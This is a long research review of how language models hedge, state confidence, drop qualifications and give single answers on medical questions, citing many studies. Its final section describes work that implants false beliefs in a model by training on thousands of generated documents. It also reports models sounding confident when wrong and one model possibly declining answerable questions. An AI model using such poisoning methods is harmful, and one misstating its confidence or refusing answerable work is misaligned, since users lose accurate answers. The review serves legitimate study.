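The best evidence that rewriting can lose qualifications comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), a study of 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles.

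Peters and Chin-Yee then checked whether each text stated its results more broadly than a report on one group of patients would. They counted three signs: a claim about a whole category ("bariatric surgery is associated with" less cancer), the present tense where a study would use the past, and a recommendation to act. Such claims can be justified, so they used the originals as the standard.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. The summaries by several newer models contained far more:

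| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The results for the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

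One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two particular doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Those details limit what the claim covers without showing how sure the writer is, so they are not hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may", and some summaries seem to have added hedges that the originals lacked. In the study's nine randomly chosen examples of broadened claims, four summaries use "suggest", while none of the quoted originals does. One abstract reported that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than another drug, enoxaparin, after hip or knee surgery. The summary said the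 study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". The summary's claim is broader, but counting hedges would make it look more cautious than the abstract.

The study shows that models can drop important qualifications, but not that training sets have lost hedges. The summaries answered requests like those an ordinary user might make, whereas a developer who produces training data can choose a more faithful model, write more detailed instructions and discard bad results.

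Rewritten text also usually supplements the originals in a training set rather than replacing them. The question-and-answer text in Olmo 3's midtraining makes up about 0.2% of all the text its base model was trained on. It could still do harm because it comes near the end of training, and Ettinger and colleagues found that data of this type tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

One of the midtraining sets consists of Wikipedia articles rewritten as questions and answers. Both the articles and the set are public, so researchers could count the hedges in each and measure directly how many the rewriting removed.

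## How do models word answers to medical, legal and financial questions?

Models usually commit to one answer, even on questions doctors disagree on, and by early 2025 they had almost stopped adding medical disclaimers. The evidence on how much they hedge is mixed. Doctors who correct AI-drafted notes add hedges more often than they remove them, but models used more hedge words than therapists did when answering mental health questions.

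A model can show some of these behaviours without the others. For example, "I'm an AI and not a doctor, but this is probably eczema" has a disclaimer and a hedge but gives only one diagnosis.

### Models' hedges beside professionals' hedges

Some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares the drafts with the final notes. When clinicians replaced wording, they introduced hedges more often than they removed them, and their changes tended to make the notes less certain. The size of the shift depended on which company's software wrote the draft.

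The draft and the final note describe the same visit, so a difference in subject can't explain the result. But the drafts weren't necessarily overconfident. The doctor is responsible for the final note, and clinicians in earlier interviews described hedging as partly a way to manage risk. The doctor had also seen the patient, while the software had only the conversation.

By contrast, *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that all three models it tested, including ChatGPT, used significantly more hedge words than the therapists did. The models' answers were also significantly longer, so length alone could explain the difference if the study counted hedge words per answer rather than per word.

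Still, models sometimes hedge where their sources don't, as some did in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee examined. This makes it harder for readers to notice when "may" is a real warning, because they also see it attached to settled facts.

A fair comparison would count the same words in the same kind of text. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) does this for chest X-ray reports. It counts 155,542 uses of 35 hedging terms in 276,778 reports by radiologists, or about 11.7 per 1,000 words. "Likely" is the most common, followed by "appears" and "may". The paper applies the same kind of count to reports by models trained for the task. However, these models are a poor guide to how a general assistant answers a patient. A better test would put the same patients' questions to assistants and doctors and compare hedges per 1,000 words in their answers.

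### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

Whether a model hedges its correct or incorrect answers matters more to a user than how often it hedges. The most detailed tests of this use general trivia, not medical, legal or financial questions.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) first developed a way to convert wording into a confidence score. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal to answer, and paid people to rate a sample of the sentences from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings. The study measured how people read hedges, but not how often people use them.

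Next, they gave models trivia questions and scored how confidently each answer was worded. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 50% means the wording doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Asked plainly | Told to hedge when unsure |
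|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% |

Most of the models sounded about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. GPT-5 mini did better, perhaps partly because it declined to answer some questions and refusals counted as zero confidence.

More surprisingly, adding one instruction (second column) turned Claude Sonnet 4's hedges from a weak signal of whether its answers were right into a good one. The average gap between how confident it sounded and how often it was right shrank from 54 percentage points to 20. The model could evidently distinguish some of its good answers from its bad ones, but its wording didn't reflect this without the instruction. The instruction made little difference to GPT-5.

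Even a well-placed hedge can be hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues note that a person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. In Case's survey of exam writers, specialists disagreed just as widely about what "frequently" means.

Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way. For example, a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure, and a user who learned this could interpret the word accordingly. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

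They measured a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. Its confidence in a sentence from the original answer was 100% if none of the new answers contradicted that sentence, and 50% if half of them did. For each marker, such as "I think", they averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it to find how much confidence the marker expressed when that model used it on that set of questions.

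Markers such as "probably" kept fairly consistent meanings on new questions from the same set. For GPT-5, a marker's average confidence differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one set of questions to another, the difference grew to 26 points. So GPT-5's "probably" could indicate quite different levels of confidence in answers about history and medicine.

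Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points. This is less impressive because its markers all had similar averages, and a scale whose words all mean nearly the same thing is easy to apply to different subjects.

Models put their markers in roughly the same order from one set to the next. Much of that consistency came from sentences with no marker, which Liu and Cohan treated as a separate category. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with the unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A user can therefore learn something from whether this model hedged, but very little from whether it chose "probably" or "perhaps".

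Liu and Cohan told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so their study doesn't show how often the models hedge by default. It also counts a model as confident if it makes the same mistake every time, so a marker could match internal confidence perfectly and still mislead the user.

### One answer where doctors disagree

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as letting a patient in a psychiatric emergency go home or holding them against their will. In the median case, the physicians split about 18 to 7.

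Each model answered every case ten times, with settings that allowed the answers to vary. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The models' recommendations did not vary more on the cases where the physicians disagreed most.

Chandak and colleagues instructed the models to choose one option. When they removed that instruction, about 99% of the answers still recommended one.

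This doesn't make a model more decisive than a doctor, because each physician also gave one recommendation per case and might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. But everyone who uses the same model is likely to get the same view, whereas a patient who sees a second doctor may get a different one. Asking a different model could help, since the models' priorities differed about as much as the physicians' did.

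The models discussed both sides before favoring one. On average, their answers mentioned 86% of the ethical considerations at stake, such as the patient's freedom or safety, with both options weighted equally.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a more common question, how soon someone should see a doctor. Five emergency physicians judged each of 667 cases on a scale from staying at home to going to hospital immediately, and they disagreed substantially on 217 of them. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then answered each case five times. On the disputed cases, each model's answers generally varied less than the physicians' judgements, and no model closely matched the spread of those judgements. Again, this compares repeated answers from one model with judgements from five different people.

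About 40% of the *AcuityBench* cases came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by physicians, and one of its themes is responding under uncertainty. But the criteria cover many other qualities too, so a model's overall score doesn't show whether it hedged when it should have.

Breast cancer specialists meet regularly at a conference to vote on treatments for which the evidence is weak or conflicting. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, gave four models 81 of the questions from the 2025 conference. The models picked the experts' most popular option 54% to 64% of the time. The models agreed with that option less than 50% of the time on questions where the experts were most divided, and 75% to 100% of the time where the experts were nearly unanimous.

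Some of that pattern is unavoidable. If experts split 40%, 35% and 25% among three treatments, a model that chooses the second counts as disagreeing with the panel, even though 35% of the experts chose the same treatment. On questions with at least three options, the models chose one of the experts' top two choices 77% to 89% of the time.

Oseledchyk reviewed the 40 questions on which at least half the models missed the top choice. The models' alternative was defensible in 14 and had good support from the evidence in another eight. In the remaining 18, the models had overlooked or misread evidence. For the 14 defensible alternatives, the problem for a patient would be an answer that left out the expert disagreement, rather than the choice itself. The test can't show how often models leave out such disagreement, because the prompt required them to choose an option, although it also asked for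 a level of confidence.

An earlier study, *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, found similar agreement (60% to 64%) for DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also tested whether the models gave the same answer when asked again, and their median consistency was at least 80%. So experts may still disagree about an answer that a model gives consistently.

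These tests all offer a fixed set of options. Early in a real case, a doctor more often needs a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain what is known so far. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, which describes a study of 21 models, reports that chatbots are getting better at naming the disease when they have comprehensive information but still do poorly at differential diagnosis when information is lacking. People who describe their own symptoms in a sentence or two usually give a chatbot incomplete information.

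The nearest legal evidence is about grading exams, not giving advice. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the examiners agreed, every model's grades fell in the same range as theirs. On contested essays, the examiners split two to one, but the models did not split the same way. None of these studies covers financial advice, and the medical results may not carry over, because Liu and Cohan found that markers change meaning between tasks.

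### Tests that use a panel as the answer key

Medical schools have an exam called the script concordance test, which includes disagreement among experts in its scoring. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds one new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. Candidates usually answer on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

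Suppose a patient is suddenly short of breath, the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is that the patient took a long flight last week. Ten experts answer first:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Marks for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual method, the most popular answer earns a full mark, and the others earn part of a mark in proportion to the number of experts who chose them. This avoids a weakness of single-best-answer questions, which would give no marks to the three experts who chose +2.

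In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a set of 750 such questions from ten collections in several countries. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers four models, and the published study covers ten. Across the collections, the comparison groups had 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully qualified attending physicians.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published study. GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Models generally do much better on multiple-choice medical exams.

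Models chose the ends of the scale too often, especially models trained to reason at length before answering, and they too rarely said that a new fact made no difference. ICT&Health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the research, adds that models tended to invent reasons why an irrelevant new fact mattered, whereas an experienced doctor would have ignored it.

This is better evidence of overconfidence than the dilemmas, because the model can express any degree of doubt and the standard allows for disagreement. But the scoring may exaggerate the gap. If panels seldom choose the ends of the scale, a candidate who always avoided them would gain marks without reasoning any better. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

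### Declining to answer

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested the newest models. Epstein, a general practitioner, gave 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug. The answer form included an explicit way to decline, so the models could say that they didn't know, unlike candidates in a multiple-choice exam.

Five of the questions had no definite answer and Epstein scored them separately. These are the results of six models on the other 137:

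| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 118 | 17 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 115 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 109 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral Small | 73 | 64 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra made few mistakes, but it gave ten wrong answers for every question it declined. Mistral Small answered nearly half the questions wrong and never declined. Better models are therefore safer here mainly because they answer more questions correctly, not because they are more likely to decline the ones they would get wrong.

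Most of the errors occurred because the models lacked the current rule. When Epstein supplied the text of the rule, 86% of the failures across all 28 models disappeared. Of the 153 wrong answers whose source Epstein could trace in an earlier run with ten models, two thirds gave an Australian rule that had since changed. A model that has learned an outdated rule may have no sign that the rule has changed, which would make a confident error more likely than a refusal.

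The five remaining questions directly test single answers. Each asked about a point of immunisation on which the official guideline gives no instruction, so the correct response was that the evidence is insufficient. Of the 140 answers, 115 (82%) gave an instruction anyway. Epstein paired each question with one on the same topic that had a settled answer, to catch models that declined every question. Models got both right in 23 of 140 pairs.

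Five questions on one subject is a very small sample, and Epstein wrote the answer keys alone. One of the 137 keys was out of date, and Epstein corrected it after 19 models gave the current rule. But the 82% could be a fluke of the selection only if the models were far better on other topics.

Claude Haiku 5.5 shows the opposite risk, which is declining too often. It declined 28 questions that all had an answer in official sources. It was right on 69% of the questions it did answer, so it might have got some of the 28 right. Nobody checked whether it could have answered them correctly, so it is unclear whether it declined too often. Epstein also ran the model through a different service from most of the others, which may have affected how often it declined.

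A model that seems too cautious on multiple-choice questions may not be cautious enough in conversation. Linzmayer and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with chat replies on 527 cases whose urgency was clear. When choosing from options, the 12 models overstated the urgency in 18% of cases on average and understated it in 12%. In conversation, they overstated it in 5% and understated it in 24%. A second model judged the urgency of the chat replies, and it agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

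### The disappearing disclaimer

Early chatbots often said they were not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined whether newer models still do. The researchers collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released since 2022 each question three times and counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

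| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included one in 1.8% of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

The steady decline in the table partly reflects which models it includes. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If that year's average weights all nine models equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then.

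Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure appears to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A plain average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. Disclaimers on images still clearly became less common, but they almost vanished in only three of the four models.

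Even when disclaimers were common, their frequency did not closely match the risk of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. The match was better for medical images, with models giving more disclaimers when scans showed signs of serious disease.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. That makes sense for their purpose, but "ask your pharmacist before combining these" is probably more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". A model could have replaced the second with the first, and the table would show only a drop in disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues also used the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any standing notice that an app displays beside the chat.

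The decline in disclaimers is not evidence that models hedge less, because a disclaimer doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future studies count hedges as well as disclaimers, which would show whether hedges have declined too.

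## Do models copy the certainty of the text they learned from?

Base models hedge about as often as people do, at least on average. When two base models continued human texts, they used about 90% as many hedges as the people who wrote the originals. But nobody seems to have checked this separately for medicine, law and finance, or to have trained a model on text without hedges to see whether its answers became more certain. A model can also copy hedges without being able to tell when one is warranted. A "may" in a medical article reflects what its author knew, and a model that copies it may have much less information.

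### Wording depends on the prompt

To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to learn how much certainty each kind of text expresses, rather than one average level. It gives a high probability to words like "suggest" after "Taken together, these results", and to an answer letter after an exam question followed by "The correct answer is".

If a model copied human text perfectly, its expected hedge rate after a prompt would be an average over genres, weighted by how likely each genre is after that prompt:

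> Expected hedge rate = Σ P(genre | prompt) × hedge rate of that genre

P(genre | prompt) is the probability that a text containing the prompt belongs to the genre, and Σ means adding up the results for all genres. The table below applies the formula to three prompts:

- Prompt A is the start of a paragraph in a discussion section: "Taken together, these results".
- Prompt B is the exam question about the man with weak legs, followed by "The correct answer is".
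- Prompt C is a message from a worried person: "My legs have felt weak since Tuesday. What could it be?"

All the percentages are invented, and the hedge rates for forum replies and answer keys are too. The hedge rates for articles and textbooks are close to Hyland's counts.

| Genre | Hedges per 1,000 words | Probability after A | Probability after B | Probability after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
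| Research article | 15 | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Textbook | 8 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Forum reply | 10 | 3% | 5% | 70% |
| Answer key with explanation | 1 | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| **Expected hedge rate** | | **14.3** | **1.9** | **8.0** |

The same model would hedge more than seven times as often after prompt A as after prompt B.

The 8.0 for prompt C is an average over many answers. Once a model has written "I think", those words become part of the prompt and make more forum-style wording likely. A single answer therefore tends to stay in one genre, and about one in five would sound like an answer key.

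A genre can have a large effect even if it is rare in the training text. Suppose the training text contains 100 research articles for every exam question with an answer key, but an opening like prompt B is 10,000 times as likely in an exam question as in an article. After that opening, the text is 100 times as likely to be an exam question as an article. Developers' published figures for each genre's share of the training text are therefore a poor guide to how certain a model will sound.

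However, imitation alone doesn't predict unhedged answers for everyone. Prompt C reads like a forum post, so a base model that copied well would usually answer like a forum user, hedges included. It would sound like an answer key mainly when someone asked an exam-style question, as researchers do when they test models on MedQA. Assistants are harder to predict because they receive each message in a chat format that little human text uses, and post-training teaches them what to write there.

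### Three tests of copying

The imitation hypothesis requires models to copy wording, which leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

| Test | Result that would support copying | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Have base models continue texts from different genres | They hedge as often as people do in each genre | They hedge at about the same rate in every genre |
| Compare fields and languages | Gaps between human texts appear in the models' text too | The gaps shrink or disappear |
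| Change the training text | A model that learns from fewer hedges writes fewer | Its hedge rate stays the same |

The counts by Varttala and Vass provide targets for the second test. A model that copies well should hedge more in an economics article than in a medical one, and more in a law review article than in a Supreme Court opinion.

A model that copies the certainty of its training text should also become more or less cautious when the language changes, even if the facts stay the same. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites gaps in other fields similar to the one Kozubíková Šandová found between Czech and English medical articles. The studies it cites found more hedging in English than in Malay articles on education, and more in German than in Chinese articles on applied linguistics.

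Passing all three tests would show that models copy wording, but not that copying explains their confident answers. A base model that faithfully copies hedged articles will hedge. Accurate copying therefore supports the imitation hypothesis only where the human text that fits the prompt is also unhedged, as an answer key is. Where that text is full of hedges and an assistant's answer has none, post-training is the better explanation.

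### Base models, assistants and people

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) came closest to running the first test in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They collected 12,000 texts from journal articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, had them write the next 500, and compared the results with what the human author had written next.

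Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3, which simply continued the text. The other four had gone through post-training, so Reinhart and colleagues also told them to match the style, tone and diction of the original. A program then counted 66 features of grammar and style in the 8,290 texts that all six models had continued properly.

The human rates below are per 1,000 tokens, and the other columns show each model group's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

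| Feature | Human rate | Llama 3 base models | Llama 3 assistants | GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("almost", "something like") | 1.3 | 89–92% | 62–67% | 50–63% |
| Possibility modals ("can", "may", "might", "could") | 5.7 | 99% | 111–116% | 104–144% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 99–105% | 128–140% | 131–179% |
| Amplifiers ("absolutely", "extremely") | 2.1 | 85% | 40–45% | 46–63% |

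The base models stayed close to the human rate in the first three rows, as copying predicts. The assistants are harder to interpret because they used far fewer of the words that Reinhart and colleagues class as hedges, but more possibility modals and more of "seem" and "appear". The three rows total 7.7 per 1,000 tokens for people, about 7.5 for the base models, and between 8.0 and 9.8 for the assistants, so by that measure the assistants hedged slightly more than people did.

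Neither measure captures doubt very well. The possibility modals include "can", which often describes an ability ("penguins can swim") rather than doubt. The hedge list is short, and most of its examples are what Prince and colleagues call approximators, not expressions of doubt. Many are also informal. Reinhart and colleagues found that post-training pushed models towards a dense style with many nouns, so the assistants may have dropped "something like" because they were writing more formally.

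In the Llama assistants, amplifiers fell even more sharply than hedges. If an assistant uses fewer hedges like "almost" and fewer amplifiers like "absolutely", more of its claims could be plain statements. Counting only amplifiers would miss this and make the assistant look more modest.

An average over six genres can also hide errors within each genre. If people used ten hedges per 1,000 words in journal articles and two in fiction, a model that used six in both would match the average but get both genres wrong. Reinhart and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could repeat the count for each genre, though the collection has no separate set of legal or financial texts. Journal articles would be the most useful place to start.

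The experiment may also have measured copying from the prompt more than copying from training data. Each model was given 500 words by the same author, including that author's hedges. It could have matched the human rate by continuing the habits in the prompt, with little help from what it had learned about the genre. Someone who asks a one-line question about a tax deduction doesn't give the model a sample like this.

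The base models' writing also differed from people's in other respects. Classifiers using the full set of features could tell the models' text from human text 89% to 96% of the time. Overall, the larger Llama model's text was no more like human text than the smaller one's.

### Does the match hold within genres?

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares genres. It places texts on six scales, each combining many features that tend to occur together. A base model, Llama 3.1, matched human style most closely overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well, particularly on a scale where most newer models failed. According to the paper, this is probably because davinci-002 had not been through post-training and its training text contained nothing written by earlier language models.

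The same paper compares a base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its post-trained version. Texts in genres that mainly convey information stayed in roughly the same region of the scales after post-training, while fiction moved further from the human texts. Medical and financial writing mainly conveys information, so post-training might change its overall style relatively little. But hedges are only a small part of these scales, so a text could lose most of its hedges and keep its position.

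The second test, on languages, would be hard to interpret, because a model that hedged too much in Czech might be carrying over English habits or might just write worse Czech. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes two collections of model-written text in English and Czech, reports that models match human style better in English, probably because most of their training text is English. It also reports that models drift from human style in different ways in different genres, and concludes that there is no single "AI language". Applying results from blogs or fiction to court judgments is therefore risky.

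*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) counts emphatic corrections such as "not a cold, but an allergy", which models tend to overuse. But in Stack Exchange answers, a genre close to a chat with a model, models used them far less than people did, with a density of 1.3 compared with 8.2 in popular human answers from before 2022. The paper describes the human writers as hedging and correcting themselves freely while the models "stay flat".

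This is weak evidence against copying, because corrections aren't hedges. "Not a cold, but an allergy" expresses no doubt. The difference was also only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the figure pools several models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

### Training on one genre at a time

For *Register Always Matters*, researchers at the University of Turku trained small models, each on a single kind of web text, such as discussion forums, news, or how-to pages and recipes. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The models differed only in the text they were trained on, as the third test of copying requires.

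The kind of text the models were trained on made a large difference to what they could do. The model trained on how-to pages reasoned well about physical objects but barely beat guessing on questions about the wider world. The one trained on narratives was better at social situations than at science. Opinion pieces were surprisingly good training text, and news was surprisingly poor.

The researchers scored the models on nine multiple-choice tests, which record the option a model picks and not how it would word an answer, so the results don't show whether the forum model hedged more than the others. One simple follow-up would be to give each model the same opening, such as "The most common cause of chest pain after a meal is", and count the hedges in many continuations.

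That would test copying in general, but not in the genres that matter most here, because the study's categories of web text don't separate out exam questions, judgments or company filings. A closer test would train one model on medical articles and another on medical question banks, then give patients' messages to both.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

Researchers can also start with a model's confidence and search for the training text behind it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) developed a method for this, called TracVC, in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training text about the question or on text about confidence.

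The researchers first asked a model a question and told it to give only the answer. They then asked for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the answer was correct. For one test question, "What genre is Foxy Brown?", the model would name a genre and then give a number such as 0.9.

They then searched the model's training text for the ten documents that shared the most words with the question and answer (the content set), and the ten that shared the most words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave (the confidence set). The content set might include a page about the film *Foxy Brown*, and the confidence set a page about confidence intervals.

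To estimate each document's influence, Xia and colleagues compared gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how training on a text would change the model to make that text more probable. They calculated one gradient for the document and another for the whole exchange, including the question, the answer and the stated confidence. They then measured how far the two pointed in the same direction:

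> Influence = (document gradient · exchange gradient) ÷ (length of document gradient × length of exchange gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means training on the document would also make the exchange more probable. To limit computation, the score uses only the part of the gradient for the numbers that represent words at the model's input.

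Finally, they compared each of the ten content documents with each of the ten confidence documents for the same question, which gives 100 pairs. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content document has the higher score, divided by the number in which the confidence document does. If content documents score higher in 60 pairs and confidence documents in 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence documents had more influence.

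Xia and colleagues used 4,817 general and science questions from five datasets. The table gives the results for three post-trained models whose developers have published their training text. The last column converts the combined ratio into the share of pairs in which the content document scored higher.

| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Combined ratio | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
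| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

For OLMo2-13B, the largest of the three models, documents about confidence had more influence than documents about the question. Xia and colleagues think this suggests that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also suggest that larger models may learn superficial patterns more easily, but results from one large model are not enough to establish that.

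A ratio of 0.78 means that content documents won 44% of the comparisons, and a ratio of 1.42 means that they won 59%. That difference is smaller than the ratios suggest, so both kinds of document mattered in all three models.

The results for OLMo2-13B also depend on the summary statistic. Its ratio is below 1, yet its content documents had a higher average influence score than its confidence documents. This can happen if a few content documents have very high scores. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because extreme scores affect it less.

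They also repeated the calculation without the number that the model had given, and the combined ratios barely changed (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). Xia and colleagues consider this a strength of the method because it makes the result robust to changes in the stated confidence. But if including the number barely affects the ratio, the ratio can't explain much about why a model answered 0.9 rather than 0.6. It may mostly measure which documents resemble the request for a probability.

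Post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but generally didn't move a model from one side of 1 to the other. Pretraining may therefore largely determine which kind of document has more influence. In OLMo2-13B, the ratio was higher on questions the model got right, perhaps because its training data included text about those subjects. The smaller OLMo models did not show this pattern.

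Xia and colleagues call the division into content and confidence a "coarse-grained approximation", because one document can be about both. A medical article that ends "we have high confidence in this diagnosis" could belong in either set. Their search also matches words rather than meanings, so it would miss a relevant page that used different words. Gradients only estimate a document's influence, while retraining the model without the document would test it directly.

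The bigger problem for the imitation hypothesis is that TracVC traces the numerical confidence a model gives on request when answering general questions. Professionals rarely write "0.9" after a diagnosis, and users rarely ask for it. The same method could trace a "probably" in a medical answer, using one set of documents about the disease and another that shares only the hedged wording. Nobody seems to have tried this.

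### What if the training text says it is false?

If models can learn a claim despite a warning in the training text, the text's hedges may matter less than its claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Believe It or Not* by training models on documents labelled as false.

Researchers wanted to see how deeply a model could come to believe an invented fact, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each fact, they had a model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. Some of the invented facts were about medicine and finance, including one that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence.

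After training on these documents, the model usually repeated the false claims and used them in related tasks, and it often defended them when another model argued against them. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough, far fewer than a pretraining set contains.

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that someone had put the document in the training data to make models "believe something false". A longer version identified the untrue parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. The model could recognise the notice and say the document was false when asked, but it still learned the claim.

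Telling the model to pretend did work when the training examples were chats. Each chat began with an instruction to act as if a false claim were true, and when the researchers later removed that instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

These labels are more like disclaimers than hedges because they are separate from the claim, like a warning at the end of a company filing. A hedge is part of the claim's own sentence, so a model that learns to predict "the drug may reduce pain" has to learn to predict "may". If the page instead says "the drug reduces pain" below a general notice, the model can learn that sentence without the notice. The results therefore give some reason to expect that separate warnings in filings and forums do little to make a model's answers more cautious, but they don't show that models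 ignore hedges such as "may".

Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing hedges. They took a set of weak documents, some of which supported the false claim only vaguely, and rewrote them to support it more clearly and directly. The model then believed the claim considerably more. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. Hedges also make a claim less direct, so this suggests that unhedged text could influence a model's beliefs more than hedged text. However, the rewritten documents may also have repeated the claim more often, and the researchers did not count hedges in either version.

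In a test of whether the source mattered, replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made almost no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

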